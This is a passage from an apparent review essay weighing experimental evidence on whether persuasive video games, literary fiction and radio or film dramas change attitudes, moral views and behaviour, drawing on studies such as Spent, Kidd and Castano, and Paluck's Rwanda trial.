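Kolek and colleagues found negligible publication bias, but they judged half of the studies at high risk of bias, meaning that a weakness in design or reporting, such as many participants dropping out, could have distorted the result. Pooling the studies does not remove an error that many of them share, and demand effects are an obvious candidate.

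Changes in implicit attitudes were larger when people played for longer and when the game used mechanics such as stereotyping or meaningful feedback on players' actions. These findings are tentative, because they come from only 18 results and long games differ from short ones in many other ways. Kolek and colleagues report no such pattern for explicit attitudes.

Researchers have not agreed on which features of a game change attitudes. *A Systematic Literature Review on the Use of Games for Attitude Change* (Kleiman, Meijer and Janssen, 2022) examined 19 papers and found 30 supposed influences drawn from more than 13 theories, most of them unrelated to one another. *Video Games, Prejudice, and Intercultural Competence*, a review of experiments on prejudice, describes a similarly fragmented field. Because the games vary so much, an average of 0.24 is only a rough guide to the effect of any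 one game.

### Implicit attitudes and why they are disputed

Someone who dislikes refugees may not admit it in a questionnaire. Implicit measures try to get round this by using responses that people find hard to control, usually their speed. In the best-known one, the implicit association test, a person sorts words and pictures as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, they press the same key for refugees and for pleasant words. In another, refugees share a key with unpleasant words. A person who is slower in the first round supposedly associates refugees with unpleasant things. The usual score is

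D = (T₁ − T₂) / S

where T₁ is the average response time when refugees share a key with pleasant words, T₂ is the average when they share one with unpleasant words, and S is the standard deviation of all the person's response times. If someone averages 900 milliseconds in the first round and 800 in the second, with an SD of 250, the score is 100 / 250, or 0.4.

Reaction times appeal to persuasion researchers because participants who want to please the researcher will find them harder to fake than questionnaire answers. But researchers disagree about whether the score measures an attitude. A person who has seen hundreds of news reports about refugees and crime may link the two quickly while believing that the reports are unfair. A game might weaken that link without changing any opinion the person would act on, or change the opinion without affecting the link.

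The two kinds of measure diverged in an experiment with *PeaceMaker*, a simulation of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Alhabash and Wise (2012) randomly assigned 69 students to play either the Palestinian President or the Israeli Prime Minister. Players respond to events with diplomatic, economic or military decisions. Their score depends on approval from both peoples, so they can win only by attending to what each side wants.

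In the questionnaire, students who had played the Palestinian President became more positive towards Palestinians and more negative towards Israelis. The views of those who had played the Prime Minister did not change meaningfully. Implicit attitudes did not change significantly. They favoured Palestinians, although Alhabash and Wise had expected from opinion polls that American students would start out more sympathetic to Israelis. These students may have differed from the public, or the implicit test may have measured something other than sympathy. Alhabash and Wise mention criticism that such tests lack consistent evidence of validity.

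The designers wanted players to understand both sides, but the questionnaire showed that half of the players came to favour the side they had played and to think worse of the other. Identification theory predicts something like this, since the player takes one leader's point of view throughout the game. Alhabash and Wise suggest that the role of Prime Minister had less effect because it matched sympathies students already had.

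A newer experiment, *A Path Out* (2025), tested whether a game could reduce prejudice against refugees. Implicit attitudes moved in the same direction as the main results, but not significantly. Neither experiment supports the suggestion in Kolek and colleagues' averages that games change implicit attitudes more than explicit ones.

Violent characters in games may also affect implicit attitudes when nobody intends to persuade. PsyPost's *Watching violent black video game characters increases unconscious bias in white viewers* describes a study that separated implicit from explicit attitudes because few people will openly agree with a racist statement in a survey.

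### What playing adds to watching or reading

Several researchers have compared a game with a video, a recording or slides on the same subject, because comparing it with no treatment cannot separate the effect of playing from the effect of the information in the game.

*My Cotton Picking Life* is a deliberately boring game about forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton fields. The player clicks to pick cotton towards a daily quota that never seems to get closer. In *Play to Win Over*, Jacobs (2018) compared the game with a YouTube campaign clip about the same issue, in an online experiment with 237 people whose average age was 23. Participants answered questions before and afterwards about empowerment, the workload of cotton picking, and denial of the problem. Attitudes to the workload changed more among players than among people who watched the clip. This attitude was the closest to what players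 had just done, so the result may not extend to broader views about forced labour. The clip and the game may also have given different facts.

Attitudes changed more among players who were aware of the game's intent. This fits poorly with the theory that stories persuade by hiding their purpose, which gives people less reason to argue back. But Jacobs did not randomise awareness, so attentive players may have been quicker both to notice the purpose and to take in the message.

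In another chapter of the collection by de la Hera and colleagues, Ruud Jacobs and Jeroen Jansz describe a follow-up experiment that better isolated the effect of the rules. Jacobs and a colleague made an easy version of the cotton game in which players could meet the daily quota in seconds, while the story, the pictures and the clicking stayed the same. Attitudes changed much less among people who played the easy version. Only the rules differed, so players must have been learning something from the rules themselves, as Bogost's theory says.

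The experiment does not show that rules persuade better than words. A leaflet claiming that workers can pick their quota in seconds would presumably also win them less sympathy than one claiming it takes all day. Jacobs and Jansz accept this and say that researchers would need to compare different forms of persuasion within the same game.

The study closest to such a comparison tested two games about abusive teenage relationships. *Power and Control* relies mainly on its rules, while *Another Chance* tells the story of a girl who realises that her boyfriend is abusive. Compared with a control game, the two were equally effective at changing attitudes, although *Another Chance* took about three times as long to play. The games differ in too many ways for this to be a precise test, but the result gives no sign that rules are more persuasive than stories.

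Playing did have an advantage over watching in an experiment described by Jacobs and Jansz. Peng, Lee and Heeter (2010) asked some people to play *Darfur is Dying*, a game about refugees in western Sudan, and others to watch recorded footage of it. The players were more willing to help refugees afterwards. People enjoyed the non-interactive versions more, so enjoyment cannot explain the difference. A recording is a good comparison because it contains the same scenes and facts, though a player also chooses what to look at and for how long.

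Soekarjo and van Oostendorp compared a persuasive game with plain information. They used *EnerCities*, a game made for the European Commission in which players build a city while balancing the economy against the environment. In an earlier study of 653 school pupils, those who had played it had more favourable attitudes to saving energy, but the other pupils had not received the same information. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp randomly assigned 46 university students either to play for 20 minutes or to read 37 slides containing nearly the same facts, illustrated with screenshots. The students answered the same questions a week before the session and again after it.

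| Average change | Game | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to household habits, such as shorter showers (1 to 7) | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Attitudes to public measures, such as taxing carbon (1 to 7) | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Knowledge (0 to 15) | +2.74 | +4.02 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Students enjoyed the game and the slides about equally, but they rated the information in the slides as more credible (5.7 versus 4.8 on a seven-point scale). They may have discounted the facts in the game because its world was obviously invented.

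The experiment is too small to show that the game and the slides were equally persuasive. With 23 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 SD, which is more than three times the average effect that Kolek and colleagues found for games. Most of the students were already keen on saving energy, which left little room for either version to change their views.

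Soekarjo and van Oostendorp found only one earlier study with a similar design, which compared a game about homelessness with a written story of similar content. Attitudes to homeless people did not change significantly among players or readers, but players became more sympathetic than readers did. Some games therefore seem to have more effect than a written story on some measures, but there is too little evidence to say how much more.

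### *Spent* and the sense of control

The most closely studied persuasive game is *Spent*, which an American advertising agency made in 2011 to increase empathy for poor people. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who must get through 30 days without running out of money. They choose a job and a home, then face a series of decisions. For example, if the car breaks down, paying for the repair may leave too little for rent, but taking the bus may make them late so often that they lose their job. People played *Spent* more than a million times in its first year, which makes it an exception to Bogost's pessimism about how many people persuasive games reach.

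*Playing below the poverty line* (Roussos and Dovidio, 2016) argues that taking on the role of a poor person in a game might increase sympathy for the poor, but might also have the opposite effect. Players' own decisions determine what happens in the game, so it could suggest that people are poor because of their own decisions. Earlier research shows that people feel more negative about a stigmatised condition when they think the person who has it could have controlled it.

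In the first experiment, 227 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk either played *Spent*, watched a recording of someone else playing it, or played a game about preparing for natural disasters. The table gives their average answers afterwards, adjusted for gender, age, income and political views.

| | Disaster game | Played *Spent* | Watched *Spent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic feelings (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
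| Belief that poverty is controllable (1 to 6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards poor people (1 to 50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1 to 6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Watching *Spent* had a statistically significant effect on all four measures, while playing it had a significant effect only on empathic feelings. But on every measure, the players' average fell between those of the other two groups. Playing raised warmth by 1.9 points, or 0.2 SD, close to the average effect in Kolek and colleagues' meta-analysis. The confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a typical effect from no effect. The 2-point gap between players and watchers could also be due to chance.

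The first experiment also found no sign that a sense of control was harmful. Players felt more in control of events than watchers did (an average of 3.4 against 2.5 on a six-point scale), but they did not become more inclined to think that poor people control their own poverty. If anything, they became slightly less so. Players who reached the end of the month also tended to be a little more sympathetic than those who ran out of money, whereas the theory would predict the opposite, because success should teach people that anyone can manage. Roussos and Dovidio's explanation is that players who lasted longer learned more about poverty.

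The well-known backfire result comes from the second experiment, with 47 undergraduates. At least a week beforehand, the students completed a questionnaire about meritocracy, the belief that people's success reflects their effort and ability. They then played either *Spent* or *Garbage Dreams*, a game about people in Cairo who live by recycling rubbish. *Spent* again had no significant effect on average. But among students with weak meritocratic beliefs (one standard deviation below the average), those who had played *Spent* were 1.5 points colder towards poor people on an 11-point scale than those who had played *Garbage Dreams*, and more inclined to blame them for their poverty. Among students with strong meritocratic beliefs, the two groups did not differ significantly.

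This pattern fits the theory well. People who already think the poor are responsible for their situation have little to learn from a game that puts them in charge, whereas people who blame circumstances could be misled by it. But the estimate is nearly one standard deviation, which is implausibly large for 11 minutes of play, and it comes from a subgroup pattern in about two dozen people per game. The meritocracy questionnaire was also not very reliable.

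The control game, *Garbage Dreams*, also puts players in the place of poor people, and those who played it reported nearly as much empathy as those who played *Spent*. Some of the gap could therefore reflect sympathy gained from *Garbage Dreams* rather than sympathy lost through *Spent*.

Later trials were more favourable to the game. *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* (Bachen, Raphael and colleagues, 2019) found that players gave marginally more to a charity for the poor than a control group did, and expressed more support for policies to help the poor. But they were less likely to sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage. Players also reported being happier with their own lives than the control group did, though the study found no link between this and how much they gave.

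A larger trial contradicts the backfire theory more directly. *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020), an article on Phys.org, reports that researchers divided about 600 students into two groups, one of which played *Spent*. The players became more likely to attribute poverty to circumstances and less supportive of economic inequality, and the difference was still there five months later. If playing generally taught people to blame the poor, the players should have become less likely to attribute poverty to circumstances.

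*Spent* therefore probably does not backfire for most players, though it might for some. Designers still face a problem, because a game in which choices make no difference is hardly a game, but choices that matter can undermine a message about people who have few good options. Players who lose may blame the rules or their own decisions, and only blaming the rules supports the designer's argument. In *McDonald's Videogame*, players blamed the rules and excused the executives. *My Cotton Picking Life* avoids the problem by giving players nothing useful to decide, which may be partly why its message is hard to misread.

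### Whether the effects last

Few experiments with games have followed players for months. In Soekarjo and van Oostendorp's review, six of the 15 studies included a later measurement, and they showed no clear trend in whether changes in attitude lasted. Four studies checked whether players still knew more than before playing, and none found that they did.

The most informative follow-up besides the *Spent* trial concerns *Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands*, a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. The game draws on historical research and presents the events from several people's perspectives. Kolek's doctoral dissertation, *Empirical research on the representation of historical information* (2020), reports an experiment in which 148 young adults played either this game or a similar one with an unrelated story.

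Players of *Borderlands* became more critical of the expulsion than the control group, by 0.34 SD on general questions about it and 0.53 SD on specific ones. At a later test, the difference on the specific questions was still 0.44 SD, about 83% of the original effect. With 148 people, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 SD, so the true share of the effect that lasted could be much lower.

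The effects are also larger than average, possibly because the game dealt with a particular historical event about which many young adults may have had no firm opinion. Kolek and colleagues later tested whether seeing events through different characters' eyes was responsible for the effects. Their paper, *Is video games' effect on attitudes universal?* (2023), opens by acknowledging that researchers do not know which elements of a game change attitudes.

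## Experiments on moral views

Philosophers have long claimed that good fiction makes people morally better. This is broader than the claim that a sitcom can reduce prejudice against Muslims, because it concerns how readers judge and treat people in general. It is also harder to test, because people's moral opinions can change without their behavior changing.

### The dispute over fiction as moral education

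The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum is the most influential living defender of the claim. She holds that novels refine moral perception, the ability to notice what matters in a particular situation. One of her examples is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, which follows a father and daughter step by step towards an understanding. She also argues that literature strengthens empathy, the ability to imagine another person's situation, and that empathy tends to make people more compassionate.

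The philosopher Noël Carroll proposes that fiction can change feelings by association. The film *Philadelphia* shows a gay man surrounded by a loving family. Viewers who had felt disgust at homosexuality already respond warmly to loving families, and Carroll thinks some of this warmth carries over.

The British philosopher Gregory Currie argued in 1995 that imagining ourselves in the place of fictional characters can lead to moral growth, and Young (2019), in *Literary Fiction and the Cultivation of Virtue*, lists him among the defenders of this view. Currie's 2020 book *Imagining and Knowing* is largely sceptical. One problem, as Currie and colleagues explain, is that readers of James can't check whether people really behave as his characters do. Another is that a novelist can make a moral outlook attractive by giving it to likeable characters, but their likeability is no reason to think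 the outlook correct.

They also acknowledge counterarguments. Ordinary moral arguments are full of rhetoric too, and a reader can put a novel down and think. Fiction might also remind people of a principle they already accept but are tempted to ignore, which could improve their conduct without changing their beliefs.

Some philosophers doubt that experiments can settle whether stories change moral views. Hilary Putnam thought that science could not test the knowledge people gain from literature. Young replies that anyone can see whether a person is able to ride a bicycle, even though nobody can put into words what riding one is like. Similarly, if novels make people kinder, their readers should behave more kindly.

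Goffin and Friend argue in *Learning Implicit Biases from Fiction* that any process by which fiction reduces prejudice can also increase it. The association that Carroll describes works just as well in *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film that cuts between heroic Klansmen and Black men attacking people. A single book can do both. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* won sympathy for enslaved people partly by making its hero humble towards White people, which created another stereotype.

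Goffin and Friend argue that fiction is more likely to do harm than good in this respect, because most writers and film-makers share the biases of their society. They cite a study of eleven television series, including *CSI* and *Grey's Anatomy*, in which Black characters were doctors and scientists but White actors often showed subtle dislike of them in their body language. People who watched such scenes seemed to pick up the bias. Viewers can hardly resist a slight squint that they have not noticed, so Carroll's answer to the general worry, that audiences can resist propaganda, may not apply here.

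The evidence for this stronger claim is thin. The television study relied partly on the disputed implicit association test. Goffin and Friend cite no experiment on the net effect of everything people normally read and watch. They think fiction probably does very little harm overall, because people absorb the same biases from their upbringing and everyone around them. By the same reasoning, a novel can do only limited good.

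### Literary fiction and reading other minds

Kidd and Castano (2013) ran the best-known experiments on the subject, published in *Science* as *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*. They tested whether literary fiction helps people work out what others think and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In the first of five experiments, 86 people each read one of six short texts, three literary fiction and three nonfiction. Later experiments compared literary stories with popular ones, such as detective fiction. Kidd and Castano reasoned that readers have to work to understand literary characters, who are complex and often inconsistent, whereas popular fiction depends more on plot.

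Their main measure was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which participants look at 36 photographs of people's eyes and pick which of four words best describes what each person is feeling. In the fifth experiment, readers of literary fiction scored 1.25 points higher than readers of popular fiction. Newspapers asked whether reading fiction might make us better people.

The original statistics already gave some reason for doubt. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When an effect is real and experiments are large enough to detect it, most p-values should be well below 0.05. In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues examined the four comparisons between literary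 and popular fiction, whose p-values work out at about 0.058, 0.048, 0.040 and 0.014. They concluded that results clustered so close to 0.05 provided little or no evidence of an effect.

Other researchers then repeated the experiments. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists six attempts. Four failed, one had mixed results and one succeeded. One of the failures came from a project that tried to replicate 21 prominent findings from *Science* and *Nature*. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight did not replicate.

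The successful replication, by Van Kuijk and colleagues, is less convincing than it looks because the researchers did not assign people to stories at random. They recruited 558 people online and kept 393 of them. Readers of literary fiction scored 27.7 on the eyes test and readers of popular fiction 26.2, a slightly larger gap than in the original. However, the researchers posted each story as a separate online job with the same description, and people picked one. The groups could therefore have differed from the start, for example if some jobs filled up at a different time of day.

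The result also depended on how the researchers dealt with people who rushed. They followed Kidd and Castano in dropping anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. In an earlier Dutch article on the same data, they had dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page, and found no effect. The stricter rule seems better, since someone who skips a page has not read the whole story. FORRT counts the two articles separately, so its only success and one of its four failures come from the same data.

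A similar argument followed the replication by Panero and colleagues, which found no benefit among 792 participants. Kidd and Castano objected that some participants had not really read the texts, and after excluding them found an advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction. In a reply, *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind*, Panero's team pointed out that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern.

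When van Kuijk and colleagues pooled the original experiments with the replications, people who read literary fiction scored on average 0.79 points out of 36 higher than people who read popular fiction, a little under 0.2 SD. The confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 1.66, so a small effect is possible, but these experiments do not establish one.

Even a real effect on this test would not amount to moral improvement. Scores depend heavily on vocabulary, so demanding prose might raise them by making readers think harder about words. A person can also use skill at reading faces to manipulate others. Participants took the test straight after reading, so the results don't show whether any benefit would last until the next day.

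### The average effect of reading fiction

Larger collections of studies do suggest that reading fiction has a small effect on how well people understand or share others' feelings. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, pooled 371 results from 70 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.14 SD. Among the outcomes examined, the effect was significant only for empathy and understanding other minds. The benefit was smaller when fiction was compared with nonfiction than with no reading, so part of it may come from reading of any kind.

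*Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) reports a somewhat higher average of 0.23 SD. This figure is less reliable because it rests on only 14 results and combines experiments with correlations between reading habits and empathy.

Correlations of that kind cannot show that reading made anyone more empathetic, since empathetic people may enjoy novels more. Reading is also not consistently correlated with morality. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people who had read more fiction over their lives scored slightly higher on a range of mental abilities, but the link was strongest for verbal ability. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (Wimmer, Currie and Friend, 2021) studied 150 students and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction had better moral cognition.

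### Tests of moral thinking and helping

Few experiments have measured morality directly. Two of the most careful are in *The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2022). They compared novels with true stories and with textbooks on the same subject, to test whether any benefit comes from a text being fictional or from its being a story.

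In the first experiment, 340 people each read roughly the first 6,000 words of one of three books on grief: a novel about a young widow, Joan Didion's memoir of her husband's death, or a handbook for grief counsellors. They then took several indirect tests of moral thinking. In one, they filled in the missing letters in words, and the researchers counted how often a fragment such as "_ind" became "kind" rather than "mind". Another, an implicit association test, measured how closely they linked themselves with words like "honest". The three groups did not differ reliably on these tests, or on tests of understanding other people.

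In the second experiment, Wimmer and colleagues gave students at the University of Kent a week to read a whole book about grief, friendship or immigration, which was either a novel, a memoir or an academic book. They tested the students before reading, after reading and a week later. The final sample was 104 students. Again, the kind of book made no detectable difference at either later test.

The experiment also tested whether the students would help. The researchers asked them to volunteer for another long study, which did not exist, and recorded whether they left an email address. Of the novel readers, 35 of 38 left one, compared with 33 of 35 memoir readers and 24 of 25 textbook readers. Because almost everyone agreed to help, the test could not have shown that fiction makes people more helpful.

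These results are evidence against large effects but not against small ones. With about 110 people in each group, the first experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was close to 0.4 SD or larger, nearly three times the average effect of fiction that the same team later found. The researchers also excluded 19% of the novel group and 31% of the textbook group for reading too fast, which may have left more patient readers in the textbook group. Most importantly, neither experiment asked participants what they thought was right or wrong, so a student could have changed her mind about immigration after reading a novel about it without affecting any of the scores.

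Stories seem more likely to change particular moral concerns than to improve people's morals in general. Wimmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Małecki and colleagues in which stories about animals increased readers' concern for the species in the story, but not for animal welfare in general. Direct tests of moral judgement have had inconsistent results. In three experiments in 2019, Kidd and Castano found that literary fiction led people to make more moral judgements in one, fewer in another, and neither more nor fewer in the third.

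There is slightly more evidence that reading can affect small acts of kindness. In an experiment by Dan Johnson that Young describes, participants read a story about kindness, and then a researcher dropped six pens, as if by accident. Those who had felt most for the characters were almost twice as likely to help pick them up. But the story may not have been the cause, because sympathetic people are probably more likely both to feel for characters and to help. Johnson and colleagues later improved on this design by telling some readers, chosen at random, to picture the story vividly. These readers were more than three times as likely to help as people told to read for entertainment. This is good evidence that how people read a story can affect how likely they are to help, at least for a few minutes.

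### Classes and films about eating meat

Eating meat is a better test of whether people act on their moral opinions, because it is a daily habit and canteens keep records of what people buy. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes.

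In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied the topic and stayed at 52% among the others.

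The receipts are much stronger evidence than the questionnaire, because demand effects are unlikely to influence what students buy for lunch. A 7-point fall in the average could mean that many students ate meat slightly less often or that a few gave it up. It is also unclear whether the article, the video or the discussion caused the fall. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), by the same researchers, found another fall in meat purchases.

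Documentaries have been less successful. In *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat and Animal Products*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) ran three randomised experiments with a film that gave health, environmental and animal-welfare reasons for eating less meat. Viewers expressed much stronger intentions to cut down. But when the researchers took care to hide the link between the film and the questions about diet, viewers reported eating no less meat 12 days later than people who had not seen it. These diets were self-reported, but a wish to please the researchers would have led viewers to report eating less meat, so the lack of any difference is fairly convincing.

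The wider evidence suggests that diets are hard to change. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled randomised trials that measured consumption, covering 112 attempts to reduce it and about 87,000 participants. The average effect was 0.07 SD, less than a third of the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for film, television and radio drama. The attempts ranged from moral appeals to rearranged menus, so the 0.07 figure does not measure moral persuasion alone.

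The philosophy class may have worked better because it combined an argument with a long discussion among classmates, or because its students had chosen to take philosophy. They also chose between meat and a vegetarian dish soon after the class, several times a week.

### Stories and arguments as appeals for charity

Young describes an experiment by Emy Koopman in which participants read about grief or depression and could then give some or all of their €10 fee to a charity for people with that condition. Those who read a real person's account were more likely to donate than those who read an explanatory text, and fiction had a somewhat weaker effect. Few people in any group donated, so these differences depend on a few students' choices.

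The explanatory texts in that experiment described a condition but did not argue that readers should help. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a philosophical argument adapted from Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by must save the child even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer argues that people who could save distant children at a similar cost have the same duty. The argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of one child in need. Combining the two did not work significantly better than either alone.

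*Engaging charitable giving* by Schwitzgebel, McVey and May found that stories were more effective than philosophical arguments at increasing donations. Online participants who read about a child whose life had improved thanks to donations gave more of a possible bonus than those who read an unrelated text.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would increase donations. Participants who read the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, gave about $4 of a possible $10, compared with about $2.60 in the control group. The entry asked readers to think about children going blind from a disease that is cheap to prevent, so it appealed to feeling as well as reason. In all of these experiments, people decided whether to give within minutes of reading. Giving took only a click or a few coins, and they had not had time to spend the money on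 anything else.

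## Field experiments with broadcasts in daily life

A field experiment is a randomised trial in people's ordinary lives. People may chat through the broadcast, hear the opposite view on another station or argue about the broadcast with a neighbour, and researchers often interview them weeks or months later. Field experiments are therefore a better guide than laboratory experiments to what a broadcast does in practice, but they can be less precise because researchers often have to randomise whole villages rather than individuals.

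### A radio drama in Rwanda

In 1994, war and genocide in Rwanda killed more than a tenth of the population and three quarters of the Tutsi minority, while a radio station encouraged the violence. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two fictional communities whose history resembles that of Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Other characters explain how mass violence develops and how people can recover from trauma.

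For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) sorted 12 communities into six similar pairs. In each pair, one randomly chosen community heard the drama for a year, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Once a month, research assistants brought a stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to the group over drinks.

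At the end of the year, the two sets of listeners had much the same beliefs about the causes of violence and the responsibility of bystanders. People in the health groups could already name all the causes of violence that the drama described, so there was little to learn from it. Many participants also rejected its message that violence does not come suddenly. They accepted that tension had built up beforehand, but remembered the killing itself as a surprise. The drama's listeners were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of what its writers intended.

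The groups did differ on what Paluck classed as social norms, meaning what people do or should do. Listeners to the reconciliation drama were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences. They were also less likely to tell their children to marry within their own group. The drama would lower a 50% chance of giving this advice to roughly 40%.

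Paluck concluded that media can change perceived norms more easily than personal beliefs, but the questions do not separate the two cleanly. Someone who says that people should speak up may be expressing a personal attitude rather than describing what others expect. Both sets of listeners gave almost the same answers to "There is mistrust in my community", the statement that most plainly described other people. It is safer to conclude that the drama changed some attitudes about how to behave but left beliefs about violence and trauma much as they were.

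The most convincing test of behaviour took place at a farewell party, where the researchers gave each community a stereo and cassettes of the drama and discreetly recorded how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone typically proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. People in the reconciliation groups more often objected and suggested managing the stereo together. They raised seven dissenting opinions across their six communities, compared with one in the health groups.

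With only six pairs, even a difference this large could be luck. The community that heard the reconciliation drama showed more dissent in four pairs and the same amount in two. If the drama had no effect, all four differences would still be in this direction one time in 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Comments about the group's ability to cooperate were also more positive in the drama community in four pairs and tied in two. Paluck calculated a 2% probability that both results would occur by chance.

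The interviews seem to provide a much larger sample, but people who listen and talk together for a year may come to give similar answers. The effective sample size is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. With 480 people in groups of 40, a correlation of only 0.05 gives 480 / 2.95, or about 163 people. Paluck found a low correlation and treated the sample as close to 480, but 12 groups are too few to estimate the correlation well. Rahmani and colleagues consider this problem serious enough that they left trials with too few randomised groups out of their meta-analysis. The Rwandan trial is good evidence that a drama can affect how people talk and make decisions together, but weak evidence about the size of the effect.

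### Short films in Ugandan video halls

Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020) ran a much larger trial in 112 Ugandan villages, reported in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*. Over six weekends in 2016, they held free festivals of popular films such as *Slumdog Millionaire*. In some villages, they showed three short dramas about domestic violence during the intermissions. In the first two, a woman's neighbour and relatives know that her husband beats her but say nothing until she is dead. In the third, a different woman tells her parents about her husband's violence. They believe her and involve the local women's counsellor, and the marriage improves.

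More than 10,000 adults attended. They were younger than their neighbours and more often men, so comparing them with people who stayed at home would have been misleading. Because people came for the main films rather than the short dramas, the researchers could instead compare festival-goers in villages that did and did not show the dramas. Interviewers returned two and eight months after the festivals and presented their questions as an unrelated opinion poll, which made people less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

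The dramas had no detectable effect on whether viewers thought a husband could have good reason to hit his wife. But women who had seen them became more willing to report a beating, by 9 percentage points after two months and 13 after eight. Among men, the effects were 2 and 4 points. In the control group, 63% of women expected people to scold them as gossips if they reported violence, and the dramas reduced this figure by 11 points. A later survey experiment (Cooper, Green and Wilke 2020, *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas*) suggests that the dramas made allegations more credible, so women were more confident that others would believe them.

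Green and colleagues also report a fall in violence itself. In the control villages, 21% of women said that a woman in their household had suffered violence in the past six months. The figure was 5 percentage points lower in villages that had seen the dramas. This would be a remarkable effect for about 20 minutes of film, but it is the least secure result of the trial. The researchers had planned in advance to count incidents rather than use this measure, and the fall in that count was not statistically significant. Reports from village health workers showed no effect, though they barely correlated with what the women said and may be inaccurate. Green and colleagues accept that the fall could be a fluke and call for a replication.

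The increase in willingness to report is better supported because it appeared in both surveys. As in Rwanda, people changed their minds about what to do without changing the underlying belief or attitude, though it might have seemed that this had to change first.

### Radio dramas in Tanzania

The Tanzanian radio drama *Tamapendo* seems to have changed an attitude, at least for a while. Its heroine, Fatuma, is a bright schoolgirl whose father arranges for her to marry a wealthy older man. She refuses, citing Islamic teachings about a woman's right to choose her husband. Green, Groves and colleagues (2022), in *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, invited about 40 people in each of 30 villages to hear either a version shortened to just under two hours or a drama about HIV. Of those invited, 83% came.

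Two to three weeks later, about 91% of people who had heard *Tamapendo* rejected the idea that a father should choose his daughter's husband, compared with 82% of those who had heard the HIV drama. But the change did not extend far beyond the plot. Listeners became more opposed to marrying off a girl under 18 when her family needed money, as Fatuma's father wanted to do, but not when her parents were worried about her behaviour. The drama affected Christians about as much as Muslims, even though its arguments were Islamic.

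Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Radio Program on Challenging Early and Forced Marriage* (2023) reports that after 15 months the 9.3-point difference had shrunk to 2.5 points, or 27% of its original size, but was still statistically significant.

Another Tanzanian trial suggests that knowledge lasts longer than political priorities. *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection* (Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues, 2024) tested a one-hour drama with 1,360 people in 34 villages. In the story, a ranger runs for office to stop the village leader from selling the local mangroves to a foreign developer. Four weeks later, listeners knew more about climate change than a control group that had heard a different drama. They also ranked the environment higher among their village's priorities and were more likely to support a hypothetical candidate who promised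 to protect it, but they were no more willing to attend a meeting about it.

After 18 months, listeners still knew more about climate change, but the effects on their political attitudes and priorities had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant. Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues suggest that the drama had made the environment more prominent in people's minds, and that other issues displaced it once nothing reminded them of it. The drama about HIV may have worked in a similar way. Two weeks after hearing it, people were 16 percentage points more likely to vote for a hypothetical candidate who promised better access to HIV treatment. This effect was much larger than the drama's effects on knowledge or stigma.

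The Ugandan effects did not fade between two months and eight. This need not contradict the Tanzanian results, because the Ugandan interviewers first asked their questions at two months, and most of any fading may have happened by then. The Ugandan films also ran over several weekends, while the Tanzanians heard a single broadcast.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

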